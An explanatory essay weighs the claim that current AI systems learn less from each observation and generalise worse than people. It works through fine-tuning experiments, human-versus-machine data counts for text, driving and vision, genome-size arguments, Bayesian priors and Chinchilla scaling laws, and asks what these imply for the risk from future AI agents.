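# Sample efficiency and generalisation in current AI systems, and what they imply about the risk from future agents

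## The premise and the arguments built on it

A person who hears a new fact once can usually use it the next day. A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may need to see a couple of dozen differently worded versions of the fact in training before it can use it. People usually cite differences like this as evidence that current AI systems learn little from each observation and generalise poorly to new situations, compared with people. Many arguments about AI risk start from this claim, including arguments about agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools to act on their surroundings. Some people conclude from the claim that dangerous agents are far off, while others accept it and become more worried.

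The best-known statement of the premise comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this obvious and fundamental. His remark is informed opinion rather than a measurement. He thinks a fix probably exists, but he declined to describe it.

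O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested how well models learn single facts. They trained small models from the openly available Qwen3 family on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They then tested whether the models could use each fact as well as recite it, for example by asking whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under lenient grading, an answer passed if it contained the relevant fact. Under strict grading, it had to reach the right conclusion. After training on one sentence, repeated in two fixed formats, the models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, because they could often state the fact but not use it. After training on 24 varied examples, the gap fell to 3 or 4 points.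 Eight times as much training on the repeated sentence brought no consistent improvement on the questions that required using the fact. Most of the facts deliberately contradicted what the models had already learned, and the models were much smaller than frontier models, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

### Sample efficiency and generalisation

The premise combines two properties, sample efficiency and generalisation. Sample efficiency is how few observations a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) offers it as one definition of intelligence. Generalisation is how well what a learner picked up in some situations carries over to different ones, and the degree of difference matters a lot. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note that the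 main mathematical theories of machine learning cover new examples that resemble the training data, and that there is no guarantee in the general case when new examples come from a different distribution. People who assert the premise mostly have this harder case in mind.

A learner can be sample-efficient without generalising well, and vice versa. A driving-school rule of thumb estimates a car's braking distance in metres by dividing its speed in km/h by ten and squaring the result, which gives 4 metres at 20 km/h and 9 metres at 30. Suppose a program has measurements only from that range and draws a straight line through two of them. The program is sample-efficient, since two measurements are enough for it to predict 6.5 metres at 25 km/h, close to the rule's 6.25. But it generalises badly, predicting 54 metres at 120 km/h, where the rule gives 144. A different program, which starts by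 treating an enormous number of formulas as equally likely, might need thousands of slightly noisy measurements to identify the squared formula, but it would then predict the distance at 120 km/h correctly.

A program that is told in advance that braking distance grows with the square of speed has only one unknown left, so a single measurement lets it predict the distance at every speed. A learner's prior is what it brings to a task before it sees any data from that task, and this program's prior supplied nearly all the knowledge it needed. An observer who counted only the measurements would call the program a brilliant learner, which is why comparisons between people and machines are so easy to get wrong.

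François Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can reach any level of skill at a task by using unlimited priors or training data, which hides how weakly the system generalises. He therefore proposed to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and to stop treating skill at any one task as evidence of it. Game-playing programs illustrate the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents that had learned Atari games on 32 altered versions of 17 of those games, many of them easier than the originals. Scores fell on most of the variations. Skill at many tasks doesn't prove that a system generalises either. MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays 57 Atari games, but *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out that it could not play a 58th if given one.

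### Learning in the weights and learning in context

Language models learn in more than one way, and the premise can be true of one way and false of another.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more probable. Fine-tuning, which the Zorvathine experiment used, is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data.

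In reinforcement learning the system tries actions, and the algorithm adjusts it according to a reward. In the usual form, as Sutskever described it to Patel, the model works on a problem for perhaps thousands of steps, something grades the final answer, and that grade serves as the training signal for every step. The model therefore learns nothing from a long task until the task ends. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes the same procedure as a way of using computing power to manufacture data, in which the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task and is then trained to predict the ones that a checker accepts. By that account, the method works only if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution.

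A model learns in its weights when pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning makes a lasting change to its parameters. It learns in context when it adapts to material in its current input, such as a manual, a few worked examples or the record of a failed attempt. Learning in context leaves the parameters unchanged, and its effect ends when the material leaves the input. An agent that saves notes to a file and loads them a week later is still learning in context.

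The same information can have very different effects depending on whether a model is fine-tuned on it or given it in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash short descriptions of fictional celebrities, always with the name first, and then tested whether it could produce the name from the description. It almost never could after plain fine-tuning, but it was nearly perfect with the entire set of descriptions in the prompt. Similarly, in the Zorvathine study, the original model scored 91% under lenient grading with the relevant fact in the prompt and 4% without it.

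Learning in context still has limits. When Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", its advantage over fine-tuning on reversals shrank, and it helped very little on questions about categories for which the material gave only one fact. Fine-tuning managed some reversals when the fact belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. It improved a great deal when the researchers had a model draw inferences in context and then added them to the training data. So more computing power, used to rewrite what little data there is, can overcome part of the weakness of learning in the weights.

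An older experiment suggests a mechanism. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) pretrained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people, and tested them on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost word for word but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly. Probes of the models' internal states showed that training on one biography per person linked a fact such as the employer to the text before it, while training on varied biographies linked it to the person's name, which the question supplies.

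Researchers still work around this. To teach models about made-up entities, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used 200 to 300 short documents per entity in each language and cited the biography result as a reason. It chose that number to imitate the way facts are scattered through real text, and nobody showed that the models needed so many. Han and McClelland compared models with people directly in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, and their finding is consistent with the biography result. People generalised robustly from a set of novel inputs on which fine-tuned models largely failed. This study also tested learning in the weights.

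Current systems most clearly lack a route from one kind of learning to the other. Continual learning means lasting learning from new experience after deployment, without loss of earlier skills. O'Neill and colleagues tried a small version of this by training a model on twenty facts one after another. When each fact came as a repeated sentence, the model afterwards answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly under strict grading. Varied examples raised this to 46%, though the researchers allow that some of the benefit may come from smaller changes to the weights rather than the variety itself. Patel connects continual learning with the difficulty of teaching a model what one wants, which he treats as separate from sample efficiency. A junior researcher picks up a mentor's way of working from conversation and from looking at code, without a checkable reward or a purpose-built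 curriculum.

### The reassuring argument

People who take comfort from the premise need two further claims, which they often leave unstated. The full argument runs:

1. The limit is real: current AI systems learn little from each observation and generalise poorly, compared with people.
2. The limit prevents dangerous agency: a system that learns this badly cannot become an agent capable of serious harm.
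3. The limit will last: nobody will remove it soon.

If all three steps hold, the danger is distant. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes roughly this argument about human-level AI. But a critic can reject any one of the steps while accepting the others, and moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who is 80% sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be only about 51% sure that all three hold (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

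Those who deny that the limit is real argue that the gap comes mostly from an unfair comparison. An adult brings a prior from evolution and decades of experience to a new task, while a newly initialised network has almost none. Ilievski and colleagues think that people generalise better, but they also attribute much of the human advantage to such priors. The obvious reply is to compare people with pretrained models instead. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that these models still need many expert examples for each added skill, whereas an educated adult does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. This reply is weaker for in-context learning, where a few examples in the input are often enough.

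Others accept that the gap exists but doubt that it will last. They think a better algorithm could bring danger suddenly, because existing computing power could immediately achieve much more. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, among others, expects that much better algorithms remain to be found. Such an algorithm might include a world model, a learned simulator of an environment. An agent can use it to predict the results of actions before taking them, and so get more out of each real attempt. AI systems might also do much of the search for better algorithms themselves. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI companies plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Success could contribute to a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without needing more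 hardware.

The remaining claim is that the limit prevents dangerous agency. Its critics think that agents may be dangerous even if they learn poorly. A developer pays for inefficient training once and can then use the result in billions of sessions, so *The data black hole at the center of AI* predicts great economic value from systems that learn far less efficiently than people. The same reasoning applies to danger only to the extent that harmful tasks resemble tasks a developer can train for in advance. For other tasks, an agent would have to adapt on the spot, mostly in context, and the fine-tuning experiments provide little evidence about how well it would do so. Commenters in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, disagree about whether an agent capable enough to replace whole institutions could remain very bad at learning from its own mistakes.

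## Counts of the data that people and machines learn from

The most common evidence for the premise is the ratio of the estimated amount of data a machine trained on to the estimated amount a person takes in while growing up. This ratio is usually enormous, but it depends heavily on what one counts as data.

### Words and tokens

Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, the total by age 18 is

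2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Patel puts the training corpora of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is right only near the top of his range. A corpus of 200 trillion tokens is about 950,000 times the childhood total, and one of 20 trillion is about 95,000 times. The known corpus sizes for openly available models are nearer the lower figure. A 2026 LessWrong post that disputes the premise lists 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. These are roughly 70,000, 170,000 and 190,000 times the childhood total.

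The childhood total is also uncertain, but much less so. The LessWrong post cites an estimate of a few million adult words a year for children under four, whereas Patel's rate is nearly 12 million, so he may overestimate how many words children hear. But a teenager who reads for two extra hours a day at 250 words a minute adds 30,000 words to Patel's daily 32,000. Tokens are also a little shorter than words on average, which lowers the ratio by perhaps a quarter. These corrections change the answer by a factor of two or three at most. For language alone, then, models learn from at least tens of thousands of times as much data as people do.

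### Miles and hours

Patel makes a similar claim about driving. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting 16 years of physical experience, he says, that is at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving, a system that steers the car while a human driver supervises.

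Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day come to 93,440 hours. The companies report miles, not hours, but 25 miles per hour is a reasonable guess for the average speed across city streets and faster roads. At that speed, Waymo's commonly quoted 200 million driverless miles took 8 million hours, which is 400,000 times the teenager's lessons but only 86 times the lessons and waking life combined. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026), Tesla's customers had driven 10.1 billion miles with the system by May 2026, nearly 3.8 billion of them on city streets. At the same speed, ten billion miles take 400 million hours, or about 4,300 times the teenager's total experience. Patel's estimate of three to four orders of magnitude therefore fits Tesla's mileage, while Waymo's gives about two.

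However, miles driven do not measure how much data a model was trained on. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo models trained to predict how nearby road users will move and to plan the car's own path. They learned from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, which is only about five times a 16-year-old's waking life. To keep quality high, the researchers left out every mile that the software had driven. The figure somewhat understates the data behind the whole system, because the models received the positions of vehicles and the layout of the road in processed form. Other parts of the system had already learned to see, from data that this count omits.

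Including simulated miles raises the count. Waymo (2023) mentioned tens of billions of simulated miles and tens of millions on public roads, and according to the LessWrong post, the company trains its driver on billions of simulated miles. The example in the table is 20 billion.

| Data | Hours | Multiple of 20 hours of lessons | Multiple of lessons plus 16 waking years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo research dataset, 5.6 million miles | 447,000 | 22,000 | 5 |
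| Waymo driverless miles, 200 million | 8 million | 400,000 | 86 |
| Tesla supervised miles, 10 billion | 400 million | 20 million | 4,300 |
| Waymo simulated miles, 20 billion | 800 million | 40 million | 8,600 |

The ratio for Waymo alone therefore runs from 5 to more than 8,000. The assumed speed matters much less, since using the research dataset's average of 12.5 miles per hour for the other rows would only double their ratios. Newer totals also make only a modest difference. Waymo counted 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, which raises the ratio from 86 to about 116.

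Tesla's mileage total could overstate or understate the data its system learns from, and it is hard to say which. Ten miles of empty motorway add ten miles to the total even if Tesla never trains on the recording. But Tesla could also learn from the drivers of its manually driven American fleet, which covers over 30 billion miles a year.

Byrnes thinks the driving example still holds despite these objections. In a comment on the LessWrong post, he agreed that comparing 30 hours of lessons with a company's entire dataset is unfair, because the teenager also has life experience. But he said nobody can take a general learning algorithm, train it for the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books, give it 30 hours in a real car, and get a driver as good as a person. He argued that if such an algorithm existed, someone would have used it, since that would have been far easier than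 what Waymo and Tesla did. The post's author conceded that some algorithmic ideas are missing but gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Neither claim rests on an experiment, but Byrnes makes the right comparison, because he allows the machine an equivalent of the teenager's earlier experience as well as the driving lessons.

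### AlphaStar

Some of the most extreme ratios come from older game-playing programs. DeepMind's AlphaStar, presented in 2019, reached the Grandmaster league in the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated 971,000 human games, which amount to 18.5 years of play at ten minutes each. It then played against versions of itself for 44 days on many machines at once. The LessWrong post estimates from the published training speeds that this self-play amounted to about 13,300 years of game time (DeepMind did not report a figure). A person can become competitive at the game in well under a year.

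AlphaStar had to learn nearly everything about the game from the game itself, because it lacked the general knowledge that a language model gets from pretraining. Its 13,300 years of play are therefore good evidence of how much experience large-scale reinforcement learning needed in 2019, but weak evidence of how much an agent would need if it started from a pretrained model.

Byrnes thinks practice inside a simulator should count as data when the purpose is to compare machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which played 40 million games against itself. Even if nearly all of those games could have taken place inside the program's own learned model of the rules, he would still want to know about the 40 million. People who play chess in their heads are mostly not paying attention to their senses, so a count of their waking hours already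 includes the imagined games. But an engineer who has little real data and plenty of computing power would reasonably count only the real games.

### Data from the senses

A child receives much more than words. The LessWrong post estimates how much more by comparing the output of a child's eyes with a large text corpus:

- Each optic nerve has about 1 million fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, a rate that comes from measurements on guinea pigs.
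- The two eyes see mostly the same things, so the second adds only about 20%, for a total of 12 million bits a second.
- By age 12 a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds, which makes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.
- A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

The child has therefore received 15 times as much data as the model. This factor falls to 4 if each token is counted as the 16 bits that a computer typically uses to store it, instead of the 4 bits of information in it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had earlier assumed eight times as much data per fibre and a corpus of only 10 trillion tokens, which gives a factor of about 170. With a corpus of 200 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range, the post's method gives a factor of only 3.

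Patel's own estimate is far lower. He thinks that all the sensory data from birth to adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean that models get far more data than people. At 4 bits per token, the LessWrong post's retinal total is 600 trillion tokens, or 6,000 times as much as 100 billion. The disagreement is mostly about redundancy. A child who spends an hour in the kitchen receives billions of bits from the optic nerves, but almost every glimpse of the room is like the one before. The post says that it doesn't discount for repetition over longer periods. Patel presumably applies a very large discount, but he doesn't say how he chose it. Until someone can justify a particular discount, it's unclear whether a child or a model gets more data overall.

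Patel and Byrnes both have a reply that avoids this problem. Byrnes says that deafblind people and people blind from birth are basically as smart and competent as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He also thinks that vision supplies more than 99% of all sensory data. If he is right, a blind 12-year-old has received less than a sixth as much information as the 40-trillion-token corpus contains, with little loss of general intelligence.

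The strength of this reply depends on the 99% figure. The LessWrong post guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might together double the visual figure. If so, a blind child would keep half of the total, which is still about 15 times as much data as the corpus contains. Byrnes says that he did not check his percentage and that the calculation is controversial, and he cites no study of blind people's abilities. Even so, many people who have never seen anything are capable, so sight is unlikely to be what lets humans learn from so little text. Touch and movement could still be important, since deafblind people have both.

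Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. This argument seems weaker, because he gives no figures and a deaf child in a signing household may get about as much language as a hearing child does.

A comparison that includes a child's sensory data should also include the machine's. Byrnes points out that the leading models also train on images, so comparing human visual input with a text corpus alone undercounts their data.

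### What evolution could have supplied

Another objection is that evolution already did the pretraining, over a vast number of lifetimes, so that a newborn resembles a trained model more than a blank one. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold the result. He gives its size as 3 GB, which is too high. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to record:

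3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 MB.

The correction helps Patel's argument. He estimates that the leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model would hold as much data as almost 7,000 genomes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections whose strengths are the nearest equivalent of a model's parameters. The genome has only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. At 4 bits per parameter, the genome could store a network of 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but this would leave no room for instructions for building the body, including the brain. Patel notes that only 1 to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, which would be 7.5 to 15 MB, but this limit is too strict because other DNA controls when and where genes are active.

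So a child can't have inherited a trained network in its genes, however many creatures lived and died along the way. It could have inherited a good prior, which may take up as little space as the one-line rule about braking distance. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the brain's learning process and good loss functions, the quantities that learning is meant to reduce. The LessWrong post mentions innate drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which direct a child's attention to useful experience.

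The storage argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that people are born knowing a great deal, but a weak reason to doubt that they are born well prepared to learn. It may even be a reason to doubt that the limit will last. If 750 MB is enough to describe everything innate about human learning, researchers might find an equally compact substitute. But we can't infer from its size how long the search would take, and evolution took a very long time to produce the human version.

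### The data needed for one more skill

Independently of the childhood comparison, Patel argues that pretrained models need many expert examples for each added skill. He cites job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, which recruit experts to produce training data. The companies seek people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who can write realistic securities filings, and consultants who can write exemplary market research. He says that each skill takes at least hundreds of such experts, and that the industry supplying them earns billions of dollars a year.

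This is a better comparison than the one between corpora and childhoods, because both learners already have an education. But it measures what AI companies buy, which may be much more than a model needs for basic competence. A company with millions of users wants its product to be reliable even on unusual documents, and most of the experts may be needed for the last few percentage points of reliability. Patel has no figures for how skill grows with the amount of expert data. The LessWrong post also gives examples of models learning from very little data, such as a leading model that can often use a new notation after seeing it once, or that correctly calls an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation. These examples involve learning in context, while Patel's mostly involve learning in the weights, so both descriptions can be accurate.

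Patel's example from robotics is harder to explain away. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, according to Patel, and their systems still can't perform complex, open-ended tasks. Someone who lives to 80 and is awake for 16 hours a day has only about 467,000 waking hours, so these systems have had more than a lifetime of directly relevant experience and are still less skilled than people.

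### Comparing learners at equal skill

Robotics is unusual in this respect. In most of the other comparisons the machine has more data but also a different level of skill, so the ratio does not measure sample efficiency. A leading language model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming, which no 18-year-old can do. Some of its trillions of tokens went toward that breadth. A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's site made the related point that people would do much worse than the models at next-token prediction, so using it as the yardstick compares the two at a level of skill that people never reach.

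The driving figures have the same defect. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is a beginner, while Waymo reports that its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is the company's own analysis, and its human benchmark excludes freeways, but if it's even roughly right, the average driver is less safe than the system after decades of practice. Waymo describes its 270 million miles as over 300 human lifetimes of driving, but if ordinary drivers never become that safe, there is no comparable number of human miles.

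Tesla has far more miles and, on the available evidence, a worse record. Electrek reports that its robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles through February 2026, about four times the human rate in similar conditions. That probably overstates the difference, because operators of automated cars have to report minor contacts that human drivers often don't report to the police. Even so, mileage is a poor guide to how much a system has learned.

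We also can't infer from the totals how much data was necessary. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that safe unsupervised driving at scale may need roughly 10 billion miles of training data, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). He had earlier suggested 6 billion, according to Electrek. The total had reached 18 billion by late November 2026, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*, and drivers using the supervised system still had to watch the road. Baniodeh and colleagues found steady improvement as they increased computing power, model size and data together, with no obvious point at which a system has finished learning to drive.

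Totals for text are even less informative, because internet text has been plentiful and AI companies have usually found it cheaper to add more of it than to get more out of each page. The size of a corpus is at best an upper limit on the data a model needed to reach its level of skill, and the true requirement could be much lower. The requirement also depends on the size of the model, since larger models need less data to reach the same prediction error. To find out how far the requirement is below the corpus size, researchers have to vary the amount of data, or give people and machines the same unfamiliar task and the same number of attempts.

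## What theory says about learning from few examples

There are theoretical limits on what any learner can get from a few examples, though we can't use them to work out how much data a particular system needs. The most basic is that a learner with no prior assumptions learns almost nothing it can apply to new cases.

### Why a learner needs a prior

Suppose someone secretly chooses a set of whole numbers between 1 and 100, draws one member at random and announces that it is 16. The learner has to guess what else is in the set. (Psychologists have tried games like this on people.)

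A learner with no preferences would treat all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets as equally likely before seeing any examples. If it is then shown 16, every set that contains 16 and 32 but not 87 has a counterpart of the same size that contains 87 instead of 32 and fits the example equally well. The learner must therefore treat 32 and 87 as equally likely to belong. The same argument holds after any number of examples, as long as neither 32 nor 87 is among them. Even after seeing 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64, the learner has no reason to bet on 32 over 87, and a faster computer would not help it.

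Now suppose the learner's prior leaves only two candidates, "powers of two from 2 to 64", which has 6 members, and "even numbers up to 100", which has 50. The chance of drawing 16 is 1/6 from the smaller set and 1/50 from the larger one, so one example favours the powers of two by

(1/6) ÷ (1/50) = 50/6 ≈ 8 to 1.

Four examples that fit both sets, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, favour the powers of two over the even numbers by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1.

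The learner multiplies these figures by the odds it gave before seeing any data to get the final odds. If it started out thinking that even numbers were ten times as likely, it would still slightly favour them after one example, but after four it would favour the powers of two by about 480 to 1. A learner that started at a million to one against the powers of two would need seven examples to favour them. A moderately bad prior therefore takes only a few examples to correct, provided that it gives the right answer some chance.

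On those four examples alone, the set that contains only 2, 8, 16 and 64 fits better than the powers of two, by a factor of (6/4)⁴, or about 5. A learner that chose this set would have memorised the data and would predict nothing new. A learner avoids this only if its prior gives such an arbitrary set a much lower probability than a simple rule.

The calculation also depends on how the examples were chosen. If the learner itself had picked 16 and asked whether it belonged, the answer would have been yes under both candidates, so it would have favoured neither.

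In theory, one prior comes close to working for everything. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method from the 1960s, considers every computer program that could have produced the data and roughly halves a program's prior for each extra bit of length. It learns quickly whenever a short program produces the data, but it would need unlimited computing power, so no real machine can run it. A learner can therefore be both very general and very sample-efficient in theory, but this doesn't show that a good approximation of one is practical to build.

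Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) apply related reasoning to prompts in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*. They argue that no model can do well on every task unless the prompt carries enough information to select the right prior for the task. They also prove that more training data cannot remove the errors that an ambiguous prompt causes. In their example, patients report pain on a ten-point scale, so two patients with different conditions may send the same number and get the same treatment. But a human doctor who saw only the number would make the same mistake, so the result gives no reason to think that people learn better than machines.

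### How much data a bigger model could save

A language model gets most of its prior from pretraining, so the premise depends heavily on how much pretraining data a model needs. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel considers the objection that current models need so much data because they are too small. Bigger models learn more from each token, and by his figures the brain has 100 trillion synapses, about 20 times the number of parameters in a leading model.

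He answers with a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters.
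- D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size. The exponent a sets how fast this loss shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training. The exponent b sets how fast this loss shrinks as the data grow.

Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from the results of the training runs.

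Patel starts from a compute-optimal model, meaning one that reaches the lowest possible loss for the computing power spent on it. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger must train on about 1% less data. The larger size lowers the loss by 1% of a × A/N^a, and the missing data raise it by 1% of b × B/D^b. At the optimum the two changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b, so A/N^a = (b/a) × B/D^b.

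The avoidable part of the loss, which is everything except E, therefore comes to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. If the model now gets unlimited parameters, the size term disappears. The data can shrink to a smaller amount, D′, at which the data term alone equals the old total:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, so D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

The saving depends only on the two exponents, not on A, B or E, and is the same for small and large compute-optimal models.

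The original exponents turned out to be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got a noticeably larger b, and the original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit is also more believable because it recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods do, whereas the original fit recommends about 70. A further fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used a different collection of web text and assumed that the exponents were equal. The formula gives these savings:

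| Fit | a | b | Data saved with 20 times the parameters | Data saved with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 4.5-fold | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 4.1-fold | 7.1-fold |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 4.2-fold | 7.1-fold |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. With unlimited parameters, it could have reached the same loss with about 200 billion, a sevenfold reduction that is close to Patel's figure of about 10. That is still almost 1,000 times the 210 million words Patel estimates a person encounters in childhood. He puts the human advantage at thousands to millions of times and concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

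### Where the scaling-law argument is weak

The algebra is right for compute-optimal models, but many real models are much smaller than that for the data they get, often because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the smallest version of Llama 3.1, the 2024 constants imply a data saving of about 170-fold. That would still leave about 90 billion tokens, or more than 400 childhoods' worth of words. Driving networks may also be kept small, since they have to run on a computer in the car. Some of the enormous data counts therefore result from a decision to keep models small.

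Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted the formula to only one family of methods, transformers (the standard design for language models) trained to predict the next token. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to diffusion models, which produce text by gradually filling in or correcting a whole passage. The best model size and amount of data grew with computing power at similar rates in both families, although the diffusion models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data for a given amount of computing power. This is some evidence that the pattern isn't specific to next-token prediction, but little evidence about learners that work very differently, as the brain might.

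Patel says other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, which is true of the three fits in the table but not in general. When both exponents equal b, the data saving is a factor of 2^(1/b), which is about 7 when b is 0.35, 32 when it is 0.2 and 1,000 when it is 0.1. A method with much smaller exponents could therefore get a huge data saving from size alone, though it would also need far more data for each further improvement.

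A bigger worry is that Patel's argument extrapolates the formula to the most unbalanced mix of model size and data possible. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original advice on dividing a budget between size and data holds up under various changes to the analysis, but that advice concerns balanced models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits badly when data are very scarce relative to parameters, and excluded five runs from their main fit for this reason. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar computing power. By Patel's figures, an 18-year-old has heard or read about two words for every million synapses, a far lower ratio. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) likewise reported that its formula for learning curves breaks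 down very early in training, when a model has seen little data.

These errors probably don't mean that size explains the gap after all. The five runs came out worse than expected, although nobody knows why. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) tested the formula's assumption that size and data affect the loss independently, using two collections of 404 and 134 training configurations. The assumption was false, with errors of several percent where size and data were most out of balance. Letting size and data interact in the formula cut the error on the largest held-out runs in the paper's own collection from 5.17% to 0.70%. Increasing both together generally lowered the loss more than their separate effects would suggest. Extra parameters therefore help less when data are scarce, so the Chinchilla formula probably overstates how much data unlimited parameters could save, and Patel's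 figure of 10 may be too generous to current methods.

Two other limitations of the formula give more support to defenders of current methods. Hoffmann and colleagues' models trained on less than one full pass through their data, so every token was essentially new. The data term therefore combines the effect of having too little text with the effect of making too few updates to the weights. The formula doesn't cover a learner that has little text but enough computing power to go over the same text again or rewrite it.

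The formula also predicts loss rather than skill. With the 2024 constants, a transformer with 100 trillion parameters trained only on the 210 million words of a childhood would have a loss of about 3.7, compared with about 2.0 for Chinchilla. This transformer would predict text about as well as a model with 60 million parameters trained on 1.5 billion tokens, which would be a poor chatbot. But people are also bad at next-token prediction, so a high loss by itself doesn't show that a learner lacks human abilities. Nobody has measured the human advantage in sample efficiency at equal loss.

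### The brain as a large model with little data

A better version of the brain-size explanation considers which resources were scarce. AI companies have mostly had plenty of text and limited computing power, which pushed them towards fairly small models trained on enormous corpora. An animal's lifespan limits how much data it can learn from, but it can grow more synapses if it finds enough food to maintain them. Selection could therefore have favoured a very large network and a way of learning that suits scarce data, even though the same arrangement would be a very poor use of an AI company's budget.

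This plausibly explains why brains are big, but it explains the data gap only if the brain's way of learning benefits much more from size than transformers do. Otherwise the limit of about 7 to 8.5 still applies, however many parameters one synapse is equivalent to, because the limit already allows for infinitely many parameters. Accepting this explanation therefore means accepting most of Patel's conclusion too.

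The amount of data the brain receives is also in doubt. One estimate puts vision alone at 600 trillion tokens by age 12. Counting those tokens would give the brain about six tokens per synapse rather than two per million synapses. That is not far from the range of ordinary training runs, so the brain would no longer be an extreme case of a big learner with little data. This argument works only if most of the visual data is useful, which is doubtful given the abilities of blind people.

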